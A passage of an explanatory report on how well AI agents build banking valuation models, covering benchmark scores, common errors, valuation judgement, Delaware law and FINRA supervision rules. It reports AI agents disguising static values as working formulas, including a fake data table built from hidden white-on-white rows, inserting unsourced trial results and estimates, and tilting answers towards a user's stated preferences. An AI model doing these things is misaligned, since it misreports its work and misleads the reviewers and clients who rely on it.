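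Krumdick and colleagues found static numbers in place of formulas in work from both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. They also found that one agent had imitated Excel's built-in data table with about 88 hidden rows of white text on a white background. A data table recalculates a model for a grid of inputs, such as five discount rates by five growth rates. A reviewer who changed an input might see the imitation update and conclude that it was sound, without knowing about the hidden rows.

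Both agents also linked forecasts to the wrong periods and combined unrelated quantities in a single formula. Like the four-year discounting of the terminal value, these mistakes produce valid cells, so Excel does not flag them.

Neither agent could handle calculations that feed back into themselves, which are common in LBO models. Suppose a company has $900 million of debt at 8% and $130 million of cash a year to cover interest and repayments. Interest depends on the average debt during the year, the average debt depends on how much the company repays, and the repayment depends on the cash left after interest. Excel can repeat the calculation until the figures settle, here at $69.6 million of interest and $60.4 million of repayment. An agent that can't build this loop may type in $69.6 million, which is correct for the original debt but won't update. If someone raises the debt to $1,000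 million, the model will still show $69.6 million of interest instead of $77.9 million.

A spreadsheet can contain reasoning errors even when all its links work. In one of Lau and colleagues' merger tasks, the agent added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue. If the forecast sets costs at 80% of revenue, this error adds $60 million of costs, and profit rises by only $15 million instead of $75 million. If costs are fixed amounts, profit is correct by accident, but revenue growth and profit margins are still wrong.

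The agent also applied price-earnings multiples to companies that were losing money. At 15 times earnings, a company that loses $2 a share would be valued at minus $30 a share, an error anyone could catch. In another run, GPT-5.4 built a merger model that showed higher earnings per share when the figures necessarily gave lower ones. That error is harder to catch because a buyer's board would welcome the result.

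When data was missing, the agent sometimes stopped looking. In a task on a company's bonds, four of five requests for filings failed with a message containing instructions for what to do instead. The agent repeated the same requests without success and finished with one of the five documents. In another task, it wrote that it needed a firmer source for a drug called eblasakimab, found none, and put specific clinical trial results on the slide anyway. It also used placeholder estimates of merger savings and offer prices with no source.

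Some of these mistakes come from banking conventions that an AI model may not have learned. When Lau and colleagues added notes on banking practice and the expected layout to each request, scores improved significantly. A bank can therefore prevent some of these mistakes by including such notes, although writing them takes some of the time that the AI was meant to save.

Another AI system could in principle look for the errors. As of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, which ranks AI agents on business spreadsheet tasks, with 34% on financial modelling but only 12% on debugging. A bank could not have used a system at that level to find the errors in the system's own drafts, though newer models may well do better.

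### Newer models and the gap between formulas and numbers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, covers many of the successors to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026). Financial experts wrote the benchmark's 103 modelling tasks, each of which should take a person at least five hours. The published scores come from 51 tasks that Vals keeps private. As of 20 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 76.67%, and each task took it about half an hour and cost about $16. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's product for investment bankers, scored 71.70%.

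Vals has each AI agent do every task twice. In one version, the agent fills in a workbook that already has tabs and labels, and Vals counts how many cells match an expert's values. In the other, the agent builds the workbook from scratch, and an AI grader checks the formulas, numbers and presentation separately. In this version, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the numerical ones.

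A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong number. The invented company's DCF has 15 calculated cells: the cash flows for years 2 to 5, five discounted flows and their total, the terminal value before and after discounting, enterprise value, equity value and value per share. If the first-year cash flow is entered as $110 million instead of $100 million, all 15 cells show wrong numbers even though their formulas are right. If net debt is wrong, only equity value and value per share are affected.

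An error in one formula makes the numbers that depend on it wrong too. If the terminal value formula wrongly discounts over four years, only one of 15 formulas is wrong, but four numbers are: the discounted terminal value, enterprise value, equity value and value per share. The model then passes 93% of formula checks but only 73% of numerical ones. The 36% of numerical checks that Claude Fable 5.1 failed could therefore come from far fewer separate mistakes, and a reviewer may be able to fix a whole column by correcting one early cell.

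The 89% and 64% in the breakdown may not describe every run. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 53.5% overall on workbooks built from scratch but at least 69% on each of the three kinds of check, so Vals must either weight the tasks differently in the breakdown or leave some of them out.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored lowest on LBO and DCF models (70% each) and highest on summaries of company data (87%). Nearly all the other models show the same pattern. Vals AI attributes this to LBOs and DCFs being long chains of calculations, in which an early mistake carries through to the final answer, while a mistake in a data summary doesn't affect the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 82% on comparables tables, where an error also may not change the final answer. For example, if an error changes the highest of the invented company's five peer multiples from 12 to 14, the median is still 10 and the value is still $24 a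 share.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because results on merger models differ between the tests. Merger models were among the easier tasks for Claude Fable 5.1 in the Vals test, at 81%. In BankerToolBench, the nine AI models averaged 35% on merger models and 47% on DCFs, and they also did worse on trading comparables than on DCFs. The most likely reason is that Vals gives detailed instructions and supplies most of the data, while the requests in BankerToolBench, like real ones, leave more for the agent to decide. An agent that has the inputs mainly has to get a chain of formulas right, but one that has to choose them can make mistakes even in a short calculation.

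Progress has also been uneven. Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, the share of cells that Vals graded as matching in ready-made workbooks rose from 60% to 81%, which still left about a fifth that did not match. On workbooks built from scratch, the overall score rose only from 67% to 70.5%, and the score on numerical checks from 60% to 64%. A bank can expect more from the newer AI models when an agent updates the bank's own tested template than when it builds a new financial model from scratch. Template work is also closer to how Rogo's agent operates in banks' existing files.

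Vals has since moved to version 1.1, which uses a newer AI grader. In Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), dated 25 November, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest modelling score of the 15 models in the detailed table, at 77.4%. The table doesn't label its two finance columns, but this score is almost certainly from the modelling test. Gemini 4 Argon has 74.8% in the same column, which is close to its 75.2% on version 1 and well above its 65.4% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), a test of other financial analysis. The best score has therefore barely changed in a month, despite a new leading model.

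### From test scores to the need for review

A person must check the AI's work, but the best model's score of 77% doesn't mean that 23% of its work is wrong, because the scores are not error rates. Suppose a grader gives one point for each formula and each number in the invented company's DCF. The version with the four-year slip earns 25 points out of 30, or 83%, which is above the threshold that Lau and colleagues use for acceptable work, yet it overstates the company's value by $112 million. Models can also lose points for things that don't affect a valuation. An agent in their test lost one for designing a slide deck in Netflix red instead of the bank's blue.

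Scores also depend heavily on what the test counts, so a single figure can mislead. GPT-5.2 earned 56% of the points in BankerToolBench and 33% on SpreadsheetBench's financial modelling tasks. It passed 23.0% of the 480 banking, consulting and law tasks in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), where the leader, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0%. According to Lau and colleagues, most of the banking tasks in that test don't require the model to produce a file.

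The samples are small. Vals spreads 51 tasks over seven categories, so a score for LBO models is based on about seven tasks, and the gap of less than a point between its top two models means very little. In the ten tasks that Krumdick and colleagues' experts graded, humans beat GPT-5.4 by 6.3 points on average, but the gap falls to 3.8 without the Rackspace task. The comparison is also weaker because a finance expert graded the human-built models, while trained data annotators supervised by an analyst graded the AI-built ones. The annotators' scores closely matched the lead expert's, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

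All three organisations behind the main tests have something to sell. Lau and most of her colleagues work for Handshake AI, which supplies AI developers with experts and training data, and they conclude that models could improve a lot with more training on banking data. Most of Krumdick's colleagues work at Kensho or S&P Global, and S&P Global sells financial data. Vals licenses some of its test tasks. These interests don't make the results false. Lau and colleagues published their tasks and marking schemes so others can rerun the test. Outsiders can't rerun Vals's private tasks, although keeping them private stops developers from training on them.

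The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Vals, writes in *Investing in Vals* that the company replaces a test with a harder one once models do too well on it. This is sensible, but it means a current leaderboard will usually show AI models well short of 100%, however good they have become, so a bank can't wait for a perfect score as its signal to stop reviewing.

The most serious objection is that if a score well below 100% proves that AI work needs review, it proves the same for human work. The human experts in Krumdick and colleagues' test scored 77.2%, and one of their ten models needed rebuilding. A paid analyst at a bank might do better, since these experts were unpaid volunteers with two to five years' experience who worked without their usual Excel add-ins. Vals publishes no human score for its tasks, so its results don't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 already builds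 better models than an analyst would.

In banks, an associate checks an analyst's model because the analyst might have made a mistake. An AI draft that is as good as an analyst's therefore needs at least the same review. To justify less, a bank would need to know how often AI produces a complete workbook with no errors that matter. The closest figure is GPT-5.4's 2% on critical criteria, but other models have since overtaken GPT-5.4.

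An agent that rarely gets a formula wrong could still produce many faulty workbooks. Suppose it gets each formula right 99.9% of the time and a model contains 500 of them. If the mistakes are independent, about 39% of its workbooks will contain at least one wrong formula. Real mistakes are not independent, since an agent copies the same formula along a row and gets the whole row right or wrong, so the true share of faulty workbooks could be a good deal lower. But no one could tell which files were faulty without opening them.

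A reviewer used to analysts' work will also have to look for errors in different places. The human experts were weakest in their forecasts, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 described the business sensibly but made mistakes in the mechanics. An associate who took a well-written explanation as a sign that the formulas were sound, which is often reasonable with a colleague, would have misjudged many of these drafts.

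## Why a valuation conclusion needs a person behind it

Suppose a reviewer has corrected every formula in the invented company's workbook, traced every sourced input and accepted the reason for every assumption. The workbook still contains several values from several methods, but no valuation conclusion. Someone has to use those values to decide what the company is worth.

### From three ranges to one number

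Bankers usually show each method as a range, because a single figure would hide how much depends on one or two choices.

| Method | What the banker varies | Value per share |
|---|---|---|
| DCF | Discount rate from 9.5% down to 8.5% | $23.02 to $28.26 |
| Trading comparables | Multiple from 9 to 11 times EBITDA | $20.80 to $27.20 |
| LBO | Fund's required return from 25% down to 15% | $18.85 to $23.42 |

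All three ranges overlap only between $23.02 and $23.42. This overlap depends on how wide the banker drew each range, so it doesn't settle the valuation by itself. If the banker had assumed that funds want returns between 20% and 25%, the LBO range would have stopped at $20.85 and the three ranges would not have overlapped.

Averaging the three central values of $25.44, $24 and $20.85 to get $23.43 is no better. Averaging gives the LBO as much weight as the other methods as evidence of what the company is worth, when it estimates what one type of buyer can afford. IVSC's current standards require a valuer who uses several methods to reconcile the results "without averaging" and to describe how. If the results are far apart, the valuer should find out why and work out which method is more reliable, since blending them is generally inappropriate. The standards define weight as the amount of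 reliance placed on one indication of value, so a weight is a judgement about evidence, and the valuer needs a reason for it.

The banker may also exclude a method altogether. According to the law firm Fried Frank (2015), the court in the Delaware case Huff v. CKx found no truly comparable companies and thought the revenue projections too unreliable for a DCF, so it relied on the merger price. Another judge might have kept the DCF and lowered the projections.

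The comparables value may also need a control premium, because the peers' share prices are for small stakes. A buyer of the whole company can replace the managers and redirect the cash, so it will often pay more. A 25% premium would raise the comparables value from $24 to $30 a share. But buyers in past takeovers may have paid high premiums because they expected large savings, and IVSC tells valuers to consider whether the same savings are available this time. The forecast behind a DCF may also already assume that the owner has control, in which case adding a premium counts the benefit twice.

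A valuation's date matters because even a careful valuation can be badly out of date within months. DFC Global, a payday lender, was looking for a buyer while regulators tightened its industry's rules. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *DFC Global Corporation v. Muirfield Value Partners, L.P.*, management cut its forecast of 2014 EBITDA from $219.3 million in November 2013 to $153.1 million by the end of the following March. Over much the same period, the private equity firm Lone Star lowered its offer from $12.16 to $9.50 a share.

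A company's value on a given date also depends on the purpose of the valuation. A Delaware court appraising shares after a takeover must exclude any value arising from the merger, while a buyer calculating its highest bid will include the savings it expects. A forced sale would bring yet another price, and IVSC warns that nobody can estimate it realistically without knowing why the owner has to sell.

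Two bankers can use the same workbook and reach different values. One adds the 25% premium to the comparables, excludes the LBO and weights the other two methods equally, which gives $27.72 a share. The other distrusts the five-year forecast, so they exclude the DCF, add no premium and weight the comparables and the LBO equally, which gives $22.43. Neither has made an arithmetic error, but their values for the company's shares differ by about $265 million.

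The DFC litigation shows how far experts can differ on a company's value. Lone Star bought DFC for $9.50 a share, and some shareholders asked the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, to set a fair value. Their expert valued the shares at $17.90 each, and the company's expert at $7.94. The judge averaged the deal price, a comparables value of $8.07 and his own DCF value of $13.07 to reach $10.21.

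The company then pointed out that his DCF used the wrong working capital figures. Correcting them, along with some currency adjustments, reduced the DCF to $7.70 and the overall value to $8.42. At the shareholders' prompting, the judge also raised the perpetual growth rate from 3.1% to 4.0%. That increased the DCF to $13.33 and the overall value to $10.30, nine cents above his original figure.

The Supreme Court sent the case back. It found no adequate support for the higher growth rate, and it wrote of the three equal weights that "we cannot discern the basis for this allocation." The judge could weight several methods, but he had to explain the weights using the evidence. A bank that pastes an AI system's weights into a presentation hasn't explained them either, however good the underlying spreadsheet is.

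### Opinions and the people who hold them

If the same evidence can support both $22.43 and $27.72, "the company is worth $25 a share" is an opinion. Someone who relies on it will want to know why the DCF was given more weight than the LBO, what would change the answer, and whether the bank still believes it now that one of the company's competitors has cut prices. Answering those questions requires someone who holds the opinion, can defend or withdraw it, and has something to lose if it was careless.

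An AI system can choose how much weight to give each valuation method and write reasons for its choice, which may be better than a tired analyst's. But another run may choose different weights and justify them just as fluently, and a reader can't be sure that the explanation describes how the system reached its number. The system also has no licence, reputation or savings at stake. A banker can examine its reasons and adopt them, and the conclusion then becomes that banker's opinion.

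A market price can be reliable even though no one person stands behind it. A share can trade at $24 without anyone thinking it is worth exactly that, because the price comes out of thousands of trades. The Delaware Supreme Court thought that the collective judgement of many people was likely to be more accurate than any individual's guess. In DFC's case, those people included potential buyers and lenders as well as shareholders.

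The argument for a human valuer is mostly about responsibility, and it doesn't show that the human's estimate is more accurate. If an AI system's estimates were closer to eventual sale prices than bankers' estimates, a board would have good reason to look at them. But the board would still have to decide whether to accept a particular bid on a particular day, and it would need an adviser who could explain why this company might be an exception and who would be accountable for the advice.

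### Where the standard and the law support this

The clearest requirement for human judgement is in IVS 105, the International Valuation Standards chapter on models. Under the edition now in force, no model can produce a compliant valuation unless a valuer applies professional judgement. IVSC defines a valuer as an individual or group of individuals with the necessary qualifications, ability and experience, so software doesn't qualify.

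Beyond a signature, the chapter requires that the valuer understand how the valuation model operates and that the people who prepare or rely on the model understand its limitations. "Valuation model" here means the spreadsheet that carries out a method, so a banker who uses an AI agent has to understand the DCF the agent built. The banker can do that without knowing how the language model works, but it is much harder if the agent also chose the peers and the discount rate and left no record of why.

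Valuers took this position well before language models could build spreadsheets. The CBV Institute (2021), which represents Canadian business valuers, told IVSC that automated valuation models are a tool and that their outputs are "calculations". IVS 105 currently uses these models as its example of a model that needs a valuer. In the draft for 2028, IVSC drops the example because the requirement applies to every model, and adds professional scepticism alongside professional judgement.

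A valuation to which nobody has applied judgement does not comply with the standards. IVS 105 doesn't set a minimum amount of judgement, so how much is enough has to be inferred. A valuer who rebuilds the weights from the evidence has clearly applied some, and one who only reads the last page and approves it probably hasn't. The standards define a valuer as a person, so their requirement for human judgement isn't evidence that AI is unable to value companies.

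In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered when a company is liable for opinions in a registration statement, the document it files before selling securities to the public. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), an opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact merely because it later proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it didn't sincerely hold the opinion, or if it omitted important facts about its inquiry into the matter, or its knowledge of it, that conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement. Cleary Gottlieb's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability* adds that a company can also be liable if the opinion contains a false supporting fact.

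In her opinion for the court, Justice Elena Kagan gives the example of a company that says it believes it is obeying the law but has never consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere and even correct, but investors would assume that somebody had looked into it.

Suppose the invented company files to sell new shares and states that it believes one of its divisions is worth $500 million. An AI system produced the figure and nobody at the company examined it. An investor could argue that no one held the belief, or that the word "believes" implied that someone competent had looked into the value. Both arguments follow naturally from Omnicare, but they are inferences, because the case didn't involve AI. Using AI wouldn't by itself make the statement misleading. If a qualified person had checked the division's forecast and settled on $500 million, the investor would have got roughly the review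 they expected.

Applying this to a fairness opinion requires further legal argument, because in Omnicare the Supreme Court interpreted Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers registration statements. Other provisions cover the documents that ask shareholders to vote on a merger.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects the directors who receive the opinion. They are "fully protected" when they reasonably rely in good faith on expert advice, and investment bankers are among the experts they often use, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010). The directors must rely on the advice in good faith and believe that it was within the expert's professional competence, and someone must have selected the expert with reasonable care, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense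 of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018).

A board that hires a competent bank is still relying on the bank if the bank uses AI to draft its model. These conditions don't require the expert to do the arithmetic by hand. Directors would find it harder to claim good faith if they knew that nobody at the bank had reviewed the draft, though that too is an inference.

A board that asks an AI system instead of a bank is in a weaker position. Section 172, Delaware's parallel provision on dividends, protects directors who rely on information from officers, employees, board committees or "any other person" with the relevant competence (FindLaw, text as of January 2026). A language model is not a person in any ordinary sense, so the board would probably have to show that it relied on someone who had adopted the system's answer. A finance director who presents the AI valuation as their own report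 might fill that role, but would then have to answer the directors' questions about it.

The protection has limits even when a human expert gave the advice. Skadden (2014), another law firm, argued that a footnote in the Rural/Metro decision, discussed below, left conscientious directors with too little protection. And Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on an expert, but not the expert.

### What tests of AI judgement have found

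The legal texts assign responsibility but do not establish whether AI judgement is good. Researchers have studied three weaknesses that matter for valuation, although mostly in tasks simpler than a merger.

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number just mentioned, even an irrelevant one. Researchers measure it by giving a low number to one group and a high number to another, then dividing the difference between the groups' typical answers by the difference between the two numbers. If an AI system values the invented company at $24 after a suggested price of $20, and at $27 after a suggested price of $32, the anchoring index is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25. An index of zero would mean the suggestion had no effect.

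*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a version of this index and presents the same number in two ways, as the output of a random generator and as a figure from a reliable source. The distinction is useful for bankers because an adviser should take some notice of a serious bid but ignore a number left over in a template. As the title indicates, asking a model for several estimates doesn't remove bias in every case.

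Earlier results conflict. The same paper describes a test of 11 models in which larger models and reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) were less susceptible. It also cites Lou and Sun, who found that stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to ignore the number or to reason step by step. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how a suggested number shifted the probabilities that six open-source models gave to different answers. The shift was mostly towards the suggestion, but its size varied a lot between models.

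The experiment closest to deal-making used simulated price negotiations. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told AI sellers to use anchoring on the other side, then scored the negotiations. The models were influenced by anchors much as people are, though reasoning models were influenced less. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) likewise found that reasoning helped more than any other remedy, though no remedy eliminated the effect.

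Better models may therefore anchor less, but valuation is a difficult case for them. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports Owusu and Feldman's finding that models resist an anchor when they are confident and remain susceptible when they are unsure, whether or not they are right. A model has more reason to be unsure about how much weight to give an LBO analysis than about a company's founding year, because the weighting has no definite answer. The request that opens a valuation task also often contains a price, which can act as an anchor.

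The second weakness is sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with the user ahead of being correct. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents for it on financial tasks. When a user disputed an answer or contradicted the correct one, the agents' performance fell modestly at most, less than earlier research on general questions would suggest. But when the input contained information about the user's preferences that pointed away from the correct answer, most models failed. The researchers all work at Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, so they had no obvious interest in finding that agents fail.

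That result should worry banks, because bankers rarely dispute the figures in a spreadsheet but often mention what the client hopes for. If a vice president tells an agent that the seller expects at least $28, the agent can get $28.26 just by using a discount rate of 8.5%. Unlike the tasks in the test, a valuation has no correct answer to check against, so a reviewer who sees only the finished file would have trouble telling whether the agent chose an assumption on its merits or to please the banker.

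Some forms of agreement are harder to spot than a flattering number. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several, including leaving out an awkward caveat and matching the user's level of certainty. In a valuation, the caveat might be that management has missed its last three budgets.

*Fin-Bias* (2026), a study of how human bias in source material affects models' financial decisions, includes a sample answer in which a model repeated an analyst's judgement as its own. The model was given the analyst's report on Bank of America and asked for its own rating. It answered "bullish" and wrote that "we believe" the shares were attractive, with a target price of $30. Both the belief and the target came from the analyst, who had applied a multiple of 12.3 to estimated 2021 earnings. One sample doesn't show how often this happens, but a reader who saw only the answer would have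 counted it as a second opinion in favour of the shares, separate from the analyst's.

The third problem is that recall can pass for forecasting. Researchers test forecasts on past events, but a language model's training data may include accounts of those events. For example, on 1 April 2014, the day DFC's board approved the sale, management expected 2014 EBITDA of $153.1 million, but the company earned $138.7 million. A current model asked to value DFC as of that day may produce an accurately pessimistic forecast because its training data included the court's decision.

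*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for this in two steps. The researchers first give a model a date but no news, and ask what happened to a company afterwards. If the answers predict the real outcomes, the model has memorized something about them. The researchers then test whether that memory also drives the model's forecasts when it has the news. In the first step, the recalled direction predicted what happened when the measure of memory was high.

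*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) applies four tests to currency forecasts. One compares GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 in the period after GPT-3.5's training data ended, when only the newer model's training data could include the results. Another builds an investment portfolio using only what the model has memorized about past currency returns, as a benchmark for the forecasts. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date may not work well. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve study in which models gave roughly correct release dates for past economic data but were sometimes off by several days.

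A live deal has no outcome yet for a model to have memorized, so this third problem mainly affects valuations for a past date, as in litigation, and banks' own trials of AI tools. If a bank tests a tool on its 2019 deals and the valuations are close to later prices, the tool may have recalled those prices. Anchoring and agreement can affect valuations in live deals too.

### Bankers are biased too

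People have all these faults too. Psychologists found anchoring in people long before anyone looked for it in software. Bankers also have a motive that software lacks, since a bank often earns most of its fee only if the deal closes.

The sale of Rural/Metro is the best-documented case. The ambulance company merged with an affiliate of the private equity firm Warburg Pincus on 30 June 2011, and public shareholders received $17.25 a share in cash, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *In re Rural Metro Corporation Stockholders Litigation*. RBC Capital Markets advised the company. Shareholders sued, and the directors and a second bank, Moelis, settled before trial.

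RBC went to trial and lost. The court found that it had aided and abetted the directors' breaches of their duties, according to Justia's summary, *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (2015). The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment on 30 November 2015 in *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (2015).

RBC's valuation work was part of the case against it. According to CaseBriefsCo's *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis*, a summary for law students, RBC lowered the valuations in its fairness presentation to make Warburg's bid look more attractive. Among other changes, it cut the "consensus" figure for the target's 2010 adjusted EBITDA from $76.5 million to $69.8 million. A proportional cut to the invented company's EBITDA, from $160 million to about $146 million, would lower its comparables value from $24 to $21.20 a share, and a $22 bid would look generous instead of low.

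Other valuers besides RBC have also fallen short of neutrality. In the DFC case, the shareholders' expert applied multiples from the 75th percentile of the peer group, although DFC ranked below the median on most of the key measures. His values ran from $11.38 to $26.95 a share, whereas the median multiples would have given roughly $3 to $13. In a later decision about the computer maker Dell, which vLex's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dell Appraisal Award* quotes, the Delaware Supreme Court favoured market prices over the view of an expert witness who "caters her valuation" to a wealthy client's needs in litigation.

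This evidence seriously weakens the argument that human judgement is a safeguard because people are impartial. At Rural/Metro, qualified people prepared the valuation and a board of directors received it, but the board failed to oversee the bank actively. An AI system with no fee at stake might have left the $76.5 million unchanged.

The case supports the narrower claim that, because people at RBC had made the changes, a court could establish what they changed and why, and could hold the bank liable. That took more than four years, too late to help the shareholders get a better price in June 2011, but other banks now know what a court may do if they adjust a valuation to fit a bid. A shareholder can't usefully sue a language model, and if nobody at the bank chose the lower figure, the dispute would be about whether somebody should have noticed it. The bank would then have an excuse that RBC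 did not have.

An independent tie-out could have exposed the altered EBITDA before the board met, but it would not reveal that a banker picked a high discount rate because it suited the bid. To catch that, someone without an interest in the deal has to ask the banker for the reason and be able to reject it. A bank's fairness committee exists partly to do this.

AI may help reduce bias in the assumptions. A banker who has seen Warburg's bid can't forget it, but a bank can give an AI system the company's documents without telling it the bid, the client's hopes or the fee. It can also run the system twice with different suggested prices and see how much the valuation changes. If the system's valuation without the bid is $26 and the deal team's is $22, the team has a $4 difference to explain.

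The benefit disappears if the deal team writes the request. A managing director who wants the deal to close may mention the price, the agent may choose assumptions that support it, and the managing director may then take the result as independent confirmation. The file would show a human opinion and an AI calculation that agree on $22 a share, even though both came from the managing director. Zhao and colleagues' agents failed in a similar situation, where the input included the user's preference.

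## Which rules require a qualified person to review the work

No rule for American banks or broker-dealers requires a person to check a valuation specifically because an AI system drafted it. Older rules still make people responsible for supervising the deal. These rules come closest to requiring a check of the valuation itself when a bank writes a fairness opinion.

The consequences for a bank that ignores these texts depend on the kind of text. If a bank breaks a binding rule, a regulator can fine it or bar the bankers involved. Supervisory guidance describes what regulators consider good practice, and a bank that departs from it hasn't necessarily broken any law. Professional standards bind the members of a profession and anyone else who agrees to follow them. A contract binds only its parties, who may choose not to enforce it.

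### Supervision of a deal at a broker-dealer

American investment banks usually give merger advice through a broker-dealer, a firm registered to deal in securities. Nearly all broker-dealers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for its members. Members include independent advisers such as Lazard and the broker-dealers inside large banks.

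The main rule on supervision is FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, which doesn't mention AI. As amended to November 2020, it requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm's written procedures must require a registered principal to review all transactions in its investment banking business and leave a written record of the review. Under the rule, investment banking services include advice on mergers.

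A registered principal is a supervisor who has registered with FINRA in that role, normally after passing the Series 24 exam. Bankers who advise on mergers or share issues register as investment banking representatives, normally after passing the Series 79. Only individuals can register, so an AI agent can't fill either role. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, similarly distinguishes an agent in the usual sense, who has authority to act for others, from an AI agent, which is a program. When an AI agent drafts a DCF, the firm therefore has to supervise the banker who uses the draft.

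The rule requires the principal to review the transaction but doesn't mention the spreadsheet behind it. A principal could check a deal's conflicts of interest, disclosures and handling of confidential information without opening the DCF. The review is meant to ensure that the deal complies with the law, not that the valuation is accurate. For instance, the four-year discounting error that raises the invented company's value to $27.68 a share isn't in itself a breach, but it could become evidence of one if the firm had no sensible way of supervising the people who sent the figure out.

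FINRA also lets firms review only some transactions in detail if they have a reasonable system for finding the areas with the most violations and the greatest risk of them. Suppose a bank advises on 40 deals a year and its principals examine ten closely. A wrong formula in one of the other 30 could reach a client without the bank breaking the rule. The bank could choose to examine a deal closely because AI built the model, but the rule doesn't require it to.

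The requirements for emails and other correspondence are more specific. The record of a review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant regulatory problem. "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." A principal can delegate some of this work to unregistered staff but stays responsible for it. It must also be possible to tell from the firm's records who prepared and who reviewed each outgoing message. If an AI agent writes a covering note and attaches a DCF, the firm must still name a person as the preparer, presumably the banker who sent it.

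A firm's procedures must also stop supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to people they supervise, or having those people set their pay. Exceptions exist for very small firms and very senior staff, but the firm has to document why it needs one. The managing director in Gabriel Stengel's story prepares client documents directly with an AI system. Even if he is a registered principal, reading the system's draft is probably part of his own work on the deal, so somebody else has to supervise it.

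### Fairness opinions

Of the FINRA rules discussed here, *5150. Fairness Opinions* comes closest to requiring a review of the DCF. Any member that issues a fairness opinion must have written procedures for approving it, including a process for determining whether the valuation analyses behind it are appropriate. The rule doesn't mention AI drafts, but it covers them because it applies to the analyses however the bank produced them.

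The procedures must also set out when the firm will use a fairness committee. If it uses one, the procedures must cover how the firm selects members, what qualifications members need and how the committee will reach a balanced view. People who are not on the deal team must review and approve the opinion. Review by a second AI system wouldn't meet this condition, since the rule refers to "persons".

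The rule gives banks a lot of discretion. It doesn't require a fairness committee for every opinion, and the condition about people outside the deal team applies only when there is one. It also doesn't define "appropriate" or specify who must do the check. One bank might have an experienced banker rebuild the DCF, while another might have a committee member read a two-page summary of it. The second bank could have a valid written process and still miss the four-year discounting error, because the summary would show a plausible $27.68.

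When a bank knows that public shareholders will see the opinion or a description of it, the opinion must disclose any fee that depends on the deal closing and any material relationships with either side over the past two years. It must also disclose whether the bank independently verified the company's information that formed a substantial basis for the opinion, though the bank doesn't have to verify any of it. An AI agent's check that the forecasts match management's plan wouldn't count as independent verification of the plan.

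FINRA's *SEC Approves New NASD Rule 2290 Regarding Fairness Opinions* (2007) shows that the rule was a response to conflicts of interest in takeovers, which is why it covers fees and who approves the opinion in more detail than spreadsheets. The rule was already in force when RBC lowered its valuations of Rural/Metro in 2011, so written procedures don't guarantee that a bank's valuation will be honest.

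### What FINRA has added about AI

FINRA's main statement on the subject, Regulatory Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), creates no new requirements but confirms that the existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. They apply whether a firm builds its own system or uses someone else's, including AI features inside software it already has. A bank therefore remains responsible for its use of Rogo's agent, even though the agent runs inside the bank's usual Excel files. FINRA also expects firms to evaluate a tool before they deploy it.

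Under the notice, a firm that uses generative AI as part of its supervisory system should also have procedures that address the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA gives the example of a tool that reviews emails. A bank that used a second AI system to check DCFs as part of its supervision would probably need such procedures too, along with evidence that the second system could find errors.

FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, comes closer to describing human review. It lists steps that firms "may want to consider", including human review of AI output, regular checks for errors, logs of prompts and answers, and a record of which model version the firm used and when. For AI agents, it suggests considering where a person should oversee the work. It also warns that agents may act without human approval and that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge for complex,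 industry-specific tasks.

FINRA published the report on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The previous year's edition listed three ways in which firms used generative AI, and the new one added a dozen, including applications that automate modelling, forecasting and scenario analysis. So FINRA knew that members were using AI for this sort of work when it chose to suggest human review rather than require it. Debevoise, a law firm, refers to FINRA's "expectations", which is stronger than FINRA's own wording. Still, a firm that ignored every suggestion would find it harder to show that its supervision was reasonable.

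### Whether a DCF is a "model" under the bank guidance

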